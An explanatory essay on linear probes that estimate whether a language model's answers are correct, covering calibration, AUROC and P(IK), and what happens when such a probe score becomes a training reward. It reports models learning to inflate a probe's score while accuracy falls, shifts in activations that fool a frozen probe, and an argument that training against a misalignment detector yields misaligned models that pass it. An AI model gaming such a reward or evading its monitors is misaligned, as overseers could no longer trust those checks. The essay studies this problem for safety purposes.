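# What happens when a self-knowledge probe becomes an optimization target

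## Background: probes, calibration and reward

A self-knowledge probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the model can answer a question, or whether an answer it has just given is right. Developers can use the estimate to decide whether a model should answer or decline, and which of several drafts to keep. Some researchers have also trained models to raise the estimate, but this training can raise it without improving the answers.

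*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, measured this on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Each problem gives three or four small whole numbers and a target. The model has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals the target, so a short program can check every solution. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. The probe separated right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly on problems not used to fit it. They then trained the model for 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32. A second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, ended with a score of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.17.

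A probe score of 0.99, read as a probability, means the model is almost certain to be right, but by the end of the first run it was right about a third of the time. The score could no longer be read as a probability, and the model had become worse at the puzzle. We can't tell from the average score and average accuracy alone whether the probe still scored right solutions higher than wrong ones.

### Activations and linear probes

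A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model passes a list of numbers to the next layer. The list contains several hundred to several thousand numbers, depending on the model. These lists are the model's activations, or hidden states. Training shapes these numbers to help the model predict text, but nobody assigns them individual meanings, so researchers have to find out by experiment what information they carry.

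A linear probe is the simplest such experiment. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* the constant, and σ the sigmoid function. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this form to test whether a model's activations indicate the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For example, with activations 2, −1 and 0.5, weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and a constant of 0.2, the weighted sum plus the constant is 1.3 and the score is 0.79. A real probe does the same calculation with more activations and weights.

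The weights come from labelled examples. *LUMOS* (2026) gives a typical recipe for a probe of answer correctness. For each question, the researchers take one correct answer, labelled 1, and one incorrect answer, labelled 0, using the model's own output for the incorrect answer when possible. They run the question and each answer through the model and save the activations at the last token, at every layer. Then they fit a separate probe for each layer, leaving the language model unchanged, and keep the probe that best separates correct from incorrect answers on a development set. To fit a probe, they adjust *w* and *b* to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for a correct answer and −log(1 − *p*) for an incorrect one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

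In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which introduced the method, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They blocked the training signal from flowing back out of the probes so that the probes would not influence the network. Rewarding a model for a high probe score does let the probe influence the network.

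A good fit also doesn't show that a probe detects correctness. The fitting procedure uses anything in the activations that separates the two groups of examples, so if correct answers in the training set also happen to be shorter or more neatly laid out, the probe may rely on length or layout. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews limitations of this kind. The central one, according to Yeung and Ramaswamy, is that a probe can pick up something that correlates with correctness but plays no part in producing the answer.

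### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, for every value *p*, the share of correct answers among those with score *p* is *p*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

No finite sample contains many answers with exactly the same score, so in practice researchers sort answers into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the average score there. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and an overconfident probe puts them below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and score, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

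$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\bigr|$$

ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, whereas *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of predictions into each of ten bins, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains the measure's drawbacks for beginners. One that matters a good deal for probes is that ECE does not measure whether a probe can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If a model gets 60% of questions right, a probe that outputs 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of zero.

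The Brier score penalises that probe. It is the average squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A score of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Always outputting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues take as the chance level. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the probe's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against crediting an improvement in it to calibration alone.

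The score could be the probability that one given answer is right or the probability that the model will get the question right on a fresh attempt. These can differ because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Kadavath and colleagues call their estimate of the second P(IK), for "I know". Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. The ideal P(IK) is 0.6, which has zero error when compared with that success rate. When the same 0.6 is scored against individual answers, its expected Brier score is 0.24, because each answer is either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two losses always equals the variance of correctness across attempts, which here is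 0.6 × 0.4.

### Ranking

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives the formula, with half credit for ties. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

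This calculation depends only on the order of the scores. *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that any transformation that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged, so a badly calibrated classifier can still have a very high AUROC. The table below shows six invented answers, three right and three wrong. Suppose the probe stays fixed while further training moves the model's activations so that the probe's weighted sum goes up by 6 for every answer.

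| Answer | Outcome | Weighted sum before | Score before | Weighted sum after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 4 | 0.982 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| B | right | 3 | 0.953 | 9 | 0.99988 |
| C | right | 2 | 0.881 | 8 | 0.99966 |
| D | wrong | −2 | 0.119 | 4 | 0.982 |
| E | wrong | −3 | 0.047 | 3 | 0.953 |
| F | wrong | −4 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.881 |

Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one in both columns, so AUROC stays at 1. The average score, which used to match the accuracy of 0.50, is now 0.97. ECE with ten equal bins rises from 0.06 to 0.47, and the Brier score rises from 0.006 to 0.44. The wrong answers now have exactly the scores that the right answers had before. Tracking only the right answers would show an improvement, because their average score rises from 0.94 to almost 1.

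A milder version of this happens with real probes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examined a probe for whether a model is complying with a request, which is a different property from self-knowledge. The study moved the probe between 20 subject domains without changing the model. Average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, but ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.156. A threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, and more than 26% in the worst 5% of cases.

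A lost scale is fairly easy to restore with labels. Platt scaling, one of the methods Guo and colleagues compare, takes the old weighted sum *z* and fits two new numbers, *a* and *b*, so that σ(*az* + *b*) matches the observed frequencies. In the table, subtracting 6 from *z* is enough. Rescaling with a positive *a* can't restore a lost order, because a right answer that scores below a wrong one stays below it.

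### What each use of a score requires

To choose the best of several drafts, a probe only has to rank right answers above wrong answers to the same question. A probe that has only learned which questions are hard can reach a high AUROC on a test set of mixed questions and still be useless for this, because it gives every draft of a question the same score. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating AUROC within each problem and averaging the results. Its probe scores an attempt by its position along the line from the average failed attempt to the average passing one. This score isn't a probability, but it is enough to rank the drafts.

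Answering the half of the questions with the highest scores also requires only the order of the scores, provided the whole batch is available before deciding. A fixed threshold depends on their actual values too. In the table, a rule that releases any answer scoring above 0.8 lets through three right answers before the shift and all six answers after it. Such a rule could work with an uncalibrated score if the relation between score and accuracy stayed the same, but further training is likely to change that relation.

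When wrong answers are penalized, deciding whether to answer requires calibrated probabilities. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.8, so a score of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.5 leads to a bad decision every time. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) argues against relying on AUROC in medicine for this reason. The scale also matters when a probability is shown to a user, who has no other answers to compare it with. Researchers who only compare confidence signals can reasonably ignore the scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does so deliberately, because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when its order is informative.

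### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reward

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on prompts paired with the responses that developers want. For each token in an example response, it slightly adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable given the preceding text. The model learns to imitate the examples and generates no responses of its own during this training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train models after the first stage, Lambert (2025) describes the main use of supervised fine-tuning as teaching the question-and-answer format that later stages build on.

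In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a numerical reward for each one. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. Training makes responses with high rewards more probable and responses with low rewards less so. Yeung and Ramaswamy use a variant that samples several attempts at each problem and adjusts the model according to how far each reward is above or below the average of the others. If two of four attempts earn 1 and two earn 0, the difference is +2/3 for the attempts that earned 1 and −2/3 for the rest. Adding the same amount to all four rewards would not change these differences. A probe used as the reward therefore does no damage if it scores every attempt too high by the same amount, but if it scores a wrong attempt above the right ones, the model learns to make more attempts like the wrong one.

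The reward can come from a verifier, a reward model or a probe. A verifier is an external check, such as the program that evaluates a Countdown equation. For qualities that no program can check, developers usually train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. *Features as Rewards* (2026) suggests that a well-calibrated probe might supply plentiful feedback on open-ended tasks with little compute.

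Most reinforcement learning of this kind includes a brake. The procedure subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one from which training started:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term contains the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. If the starting model would write a response once in a thousand tries and the trained model writes it once in ten, that response contributes log 100, about 4.6, each time it appears. The coefficient β scales the penalty, so at β = 0.1 that response needs 0.46 of extra reward to offset it. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and slows learning. The penalty applies whether or not a change is an improvement,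 so it limits how far the model can exploit a flawed reward but doesn't fix the flaw.

Goodhart's law describes the problem with flawed rewards, and Lambert quotes its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In language models, the usual pattern is that the reward keeps climbing while the quality people care about rises and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same task. Here the model gets better at earning the reward on new examples too, but the reward does not quite measure what people care about. A held-out test of the probe gives little warning of this problem. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe did very well on its test, but the solutions in that test came from a model that had not yet been trained to raise the probe's score.

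## How P(IK) heads and hallucination probes are built

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the labels used to fit it. A label can record how often a model gets a question right, whether a particular answer is right, or whether a name in a long text is made up. The calculation that turns activations into a score is almost the same in each case.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, built two estimates of correctness for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the first, P(True), the model answers a question and is then asked, in a new prompt containing the question and answer, whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it assigns to "true", and it needs no extra training. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty worked examples made it reasonably calibrated. Showing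 the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

P(IK) needs no proposed answer. It estimates from the question alone how likely the model is to get it right. To make the labels, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them against the answer key. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The cross-entropy loss for that question is then

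$$-20 \log p - 10 \log(1 - p)$$

which is smallest at *p* = 20/30, so the best possible score is the share of sampled answers that were right.

The score comes from a value head, an extra output that turns the activations at the question's last token into a single number. It works much like a linear probe, except that Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, so training could adapt the activations to the head. Fitting a linear probe leaves the model unchanged.

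A high success rate doesn't always mean knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model that picks numbers at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three-quarters of the time, so its ideal P(IK) is about 0.75.

### How well P(IK) transfers

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA, the trivia dataset used for training. Kadavath and colleagues then tested it on other tasks. The table compares two 52-billion-parameter models, one trained for P(IK) on trivia alone and the other on the first four tasks listed. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the missing last word of a passage.

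| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking survived the change from trivia to arithmetic better than calibration did. The trivia-trained head put arithmetic questions in nearly the right order, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always outputting 0.5. Most of the errors on new tasks were scores that were too low. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K, but the scores there went from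 mostly too low to too high.

P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt, although its training questions came without any. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints for maths problems also raised it. Even misleading hints did so to some extent, though less than hints that led to the correct answer.

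### Token-level hallucination probes

P(IK) gives one number per question, which is of limited use for a long answer that gets some details right and invents others. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because these have a clear beginning and end in the text.

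Obeso and colleagues used another language model to label their data. Each model they studied wrote long, detailed answers on subjects such as people, court cases and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities, looked for evidence and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true detail that the search failed to confirm got the same label as an invented one. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled entities. In a second check, they inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

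The probe is also linear and gives each token its own score. It takes its activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may lie entirely in the last digits. The training loss therefore has one part that compares every token's score with the label and another that uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. Training begins with the first part and gradually shifts to the second. The loss also gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of the far more numerous tokens outside them. These choices help the probe find errors, but they aren't designed to calibrate its scores.

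Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's own weights. Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, a KL penalty for departing from the original model kept this change close to zero, and detection had an AUROC of 0.89. With little penalty, some versions seemed to admit uncertainty more often, though Obeso and colleagues call this observation anecdotal.

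The next table gives AUROC for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions. LongFact and HealthBench require long answers, and MATH consists of maths problems.

| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
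| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the model's probability is spread across the groups. This sampling takes a lot of compute, so in 2024 Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which predict the spread directly from the activations and do slightly worse than the full procedure. The probes' training labels measure how much a model's answers differ in meaning, so a model that makes the same mistake every time has low semantic entropy.

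The probes' advantage is largest on long answers. On short trivia questions, the smaller Llama model's token-level entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in each next-token prediction, did better than the linear probe (0.94 against 0.92). The MATH result is more surprising, because the probes were trained on labelled entities and the maths solutions contain few of them. The probes must have learned to detect something broader than invented names, though the AUROC doesn't show what it is.

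Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to decide when Llama-3.3-70B should answer questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped generating and returned an "I don't know" response. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised accuracy on the questions it still attempted, but meaningfully reducing hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

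### What the activations add

Azaria and Mitchell built an early classifier of this kind in 2023. They trained it on the activations that true and false statements produced, and found that it separated the two more accurately than the model's output probabilities did. More recent comparisons are less favourable to probes. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They compared probes with output confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Confidence had the higher AUROC in five of the seven models, by 0.02 to 0.10. Probes had the higher AUROC only in the two smallest models, where neither method worked well. If anything, the comparison favoured the probes, since it used the best of five token positions for each.

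This comparison isn't conclusive for probes in general. Roy and colleagues fitted each probe on at most 500 labelled questions, though they first compressed the activations to fewer than 200 numbers. Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 labelled responses, which may partly explain why their probes did better. Probes can also give a score before the model has written anything, when there is no output confidence to measure, and AUROC doesn't capture this advantage.

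To find where in the activations the hallucination signal lies, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, took the difference, δ, between the average activations for factual and hallucinated responses. The simplest probe scores a response with activations *h* as δ · *h*. Across three models and three datasets, it reached an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a well-tuned linear probe using all the activations. Most of the gap came from the way activations vary together. A linear method that corrects for this reached 0.920. When they removed the direction δ from the activations, detection fell to chance.

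A major limitation of these results is that the models were processing factual and hallucinated responses taken from the datasets, rather than text they had written themselves. When Lee and colleagues applied a direction found this way to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written, AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The directions for different datasets were also nearly orthogonal. A mean shift therefore describes the signal within each dataset quite well, but there is no sign here of a single direction for truth.

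### Whether the score reflects self-knowledge

Obeso and colleagues took a probe trained on one model (the reading model), ran another model's text through the reading model, and had the probe score it. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the reading model's own text. The probe had no access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, so it can't have been detecting that model's uncertainty, which makes the word "self-knowledge" hard to defend. It may have relied on facts that the reading model knew, on how obscure the topic was, or on the style of the answer. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, which fits the first explanation, although larger models also had larger adapters.

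*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with whole language models trained to predict correctness. Given only the question, Llama3-70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2% accurate at the same task. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. A substantial part of the signal came from how the answer was phrased.

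In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder was too small to store many of the answers, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. It could exploit patterns in the questions. For example, a model may be good at science questions and bad at history questions, and yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. On the factual questions in ParaRel, the encoder reached 0.83 and a probe on Llama's activations reached 0.89. When the test questions came from different subject areas than the training questions, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. The probe used some information that the encoder lacked, but much of its original score came from identifying the subject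 area.

Models that process images provide an even clearer case. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) predicted errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an AUROC of 0.79 from features of the image alone, before the model had combined them with the question. Without the question, a probe can't tell whether the model knows the answer, so it can only learn that some kinds of images tend to go with errors.

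Difficulty is probably the most important of these correlates. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fitted probes to activations from before the model answered. The probes' estimates of how hard maths problems are for people had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true values, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for their estimates of the model's own success rate. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that leaving question difficulty out of the baseline roughly tripled the apparent contribution of the activations, though the estimation method also changed between the two tests. On a logic task, some signal remained when the question stayed the same, so difficulty can't account for all of it.

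The best evidence that P(IK) reflects something specific to the model comes from questions that only one of two models answers correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two models of the same size with different training data. On trivia questions that only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's average was higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other did, but only by about 0.06.

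*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) made a broader version of this comparison. On ordinary test sets, a probe on another model usually predicted a model's correctness about as well as a probe on the model itself. Both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a good prediction for one was usually good for the other. On the remaining factual questions, a model's own probe had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC. It had no advantage on maths. This seems to me the fairest test of the term "self-knowledge", and the result is consistent with models having a little of it about facts.

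Even this signal may reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguished two kinds of wrong answer. Some had little connection to the subject of the question, such as a guess at the birthplace of someone the model knew nothing about. Others came from a strong association, such as answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. A probe on Llama-3-8B separated the unconnected guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for association errors was only 0.69. Association errors made up about 16% of Llama's wrong answers, and a larger share for well-known subjects. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly reports that when the names in a question and its answer occurred together more often, models were more confident in wrong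 answers and detectors performed worse. In the group with the strongest associations, most detectors were barely better than chance.

### Why correlates matter more under optimization

Relying on a correlate is often fine when the score is used only to assess answers. For example, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do. But on the three datasets that Lee and colleagues used, length was only slightly better than guessing.

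Suppose a model writes 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 40 of the short answers and 20 of the long ones are right. A probe that detects only length gives every short answer 0.8 and every long answer 0.4. It is perfectly calibrated on these answers, and its AUROC is 0.71. Keeping only the answers that score 0.8 raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, even though the probe doesn't detect correctness itself.

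Now suppose training rewards the model for a high score, and it learns to write every answer briefly without learning any new facts. All 100 answers now score 0.8, up from an average of 0.6, but still only 60 are right. The probe is overconfident by 0.2, and its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same score. Length predicted correctness only because of how the model happened to write, and training changed that.

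A linear probe doesn't prevent this, because anything that raises its weighted sum raises the score, whether the model has found a better answer or only changed its wording. If a change in wording is easier to learn, training will tend to produce that change first.

A probe may detect features that merely correlate with correctness, and a model can exploit some of these more easily than others. The model can't change the difficulty of a question it has been given. If a probe detects only difficulty, it gives every attempt at the same question the same score, so training that compares those attempts gets no signal from it. The model can change the length, phrasing and tone of its answer, and in a long open-ended answer it can also choose which facts to mention. A probe that responds to strong associations could also reward a familiar wrong answer over an unfamiliar right one.

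Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is an early example of a probe that tested well but had learned a correlate of truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that negating the test sentences reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Before using a probe as a reward, developers can look for some of these problems by comparing it with a predictor that uses only the question or only the answer's length, and by checking how well it ranks different answers to the same question.

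## What makes a probe's score an optimization target

A probe's score becomes an optimization target as soon as a system favours answers, or whole models, that score well. The consequences depend on what the system can change to get a better score. It may only be able to choose between finished answers, or it may also be able to change which answers the model tends to write, or even the activations the model produces for the same words.

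### From logging to training

Developers can use a score in several ways, listed here roughly from the least pressure to the most.

| Use | What the score affects |
|---|---|
| Logging | Nothing, unless somebody acts on the logs |
| Threshold | Whether the user sees an answer |
| Selection among samples | Which of several finished drafts the user sees |
| Filtering or labelling training data | Which answers the model later learns to imitate |
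| Detached reward | How probable the model's own responses become |
| Attached loss | The activations that the probe reads, even for unchanged text |

The order is only rough, because the amount of optimization matters too. Picking the best of 60,000 drafts may exploit a probe's errors more than a few training steps in which the score is a small part of the reward. Even logging can make the score a target, if developers train twenty versions of a model and release the one with the best logged scores.

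The biggest change comes when developers go from choosing among outputs to training on the score. An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why, using a test for misaligned models rather than a self-knowledge probe. Suppose 10 of every 100 training runs produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. If developers discard every model that fails and train a new one from scratch, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100, so the model they end up with has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train each model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to its weights to do so, all 100 may pass while still only 10 are aligned.

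The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, whereas the 10% is a guess about what training would do. Commenters on the post pointed out that the chances of success are probably correlated. If every training method fails, discarding models doesn't help. Similarly, when a model doesn't know an answer, all its drafts are likely to be wrong, including the best-scoring one.

Filtering training data is an intermediate case. The filter only chooses among existing answers, but the model then learns from the ones that pass and may pick up their length or tone as well as their content. If developers repeat the filtering and training many times, the process comes close to using the score as a reward.

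### Attached and detached scores

There are two ways for training to improve a probe's score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, separate them in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They mostly study probes for unwanted properties, so the score enters training as a penalty. In a simplified version with one score *s* per response, the gradient of the expected penalty is

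$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\rho(s)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{sampling term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho'(s)\, \nabla_\theta s\bigr]}_{\text{activation term}}$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for the prompt and *y* for the response. The function ρ turns the score into a penalty, and ρ′ is its slope. The gradient points in the direction that increases the penalty fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The sampling term makes heavily penalised responses less probable. The activation term changes the model's activations so that the same response gets a lower score.

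Suppose a model answers a question with an invented date half the time and with "I don't know" the other half. A hallucination probe scores the invented date 0.9 and "I don't know" 0.1. If the penalty equals the score, the average penalty is 0.5. The sampling term can reduce it to 0.18 by making the model say "I don't know" 90% of the time. The activation term can reduce it to 0.1 by changing the activations so that the invented date also scores 0.1, even if the model still invents a date half the time. But the same weights produce both the activations and the text, so changing the activations may also make the model invent dates less often.

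Detaching the score means treating it as a constant, so that no gradient flows through it. This removes the activation term and leaves the sampling term. Some experiments use both routes at once. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) does this in a coding task. It takes the score of a frozen probe for reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the intended task), subtracts it from the reward, and also adds it to the loss without detaching it.

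### The choice of reader copy

Fel and colleagues point out that detaching the score doesn't keep the probe's readings fixed. If the probe reads the live policy, each update changes the activations a little, so the same answer may score 0.6 at one step and 0.8 a hundred steps later. With a detached score, the gradient doesn't push directly for this drift, but the drift can still make the probe less reliable.

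Developers can avoid it by keeping a copy of the starting model and having the probe read that copy's activations on the new text. A given answer's score then never changes, so the policy can only raise its scores by writing something different. If developers periodically reload the copy, scores stay fixed between reloads and change abruptly at each one. In Fel and colleagues' reward-hacking experiments, the original probe lost most of its accuracy on the live policy when they attached the score, but kept most of it when they didn't.

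A frozen copy has a particular drawback for self-knowledge probes because it doesn't learn new facts that further training teaches the policy. The probe may therefore score a correct new answer as made up. This is probably a minor problem when training mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows, since Obeso and colleagues' hallucination probes worked nearly as well on text from other models.

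### When calibration survives

With a frozen probe and a frozen reader copy, the score *s*(*x*, *y*) depends only on the prompt and the response. Suppose this score is the whole reward and training includes the usual KL penalty with coefficient β. For each prompt, the best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective using π\*:

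$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy π, and its minimum is zero, reached when π equals π\*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and credits Korbak and colleagues with a clean statement of it for language models in 2022.

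Now take all the possible answers to one prompt that have the same score *v*. Training multiplies the probability of each by the same number, exp(*v*/β)/*Z*(*x*), so their shares relative to one another stay the same. If 70% of the answers with that score were right before training, 70% are right afterwards:

$$\Pr{}^*(\text{right} \mid x, s = v) = \Pr{}_{\text{ref}}(\text{right} \mid x, s = v)$$

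Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that equally rewarded outputs keep their original probability ratio at the optimum. A probe that is calibrated within each prompt therefore stays calibrated, however weak the KL penalty. Accuracy then equals the average score, so raising the average score raises accuracy by the same amount.

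A probe can get worse at ranking answers even if it stays calibrated. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question score 0.8 and half score 0.2, and the probe is calibrated, so 80% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones are right. AUROC is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.50. At β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a high-scoring answer by exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20. About 95% of the answers now score 0.8, and accuracy rises to 0.77. The probe is still perfectly calibrated, but AUROC has fallen to 0.58 because most right and wrong answers now have the same score. A drop in AUROC after training therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe has stopped working.

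The same argument applies to any reward that depends on the answer only through the score, and to choosing the best of several drafts. It doesn't apply to a reward that also includes a verifier's verdict. In that case, right answers become more common relative to wrong answers with the same score, and an initially calibrated probe becomes underconfident.

Calibration on average over prompts is a weaker property, and it may be lost. The next example has two invented questions, one easy and one hard, which users ask equally often.

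| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers scoring 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of answers scoring 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Share of answers scoring 0.8, before training | 90% | 10% |
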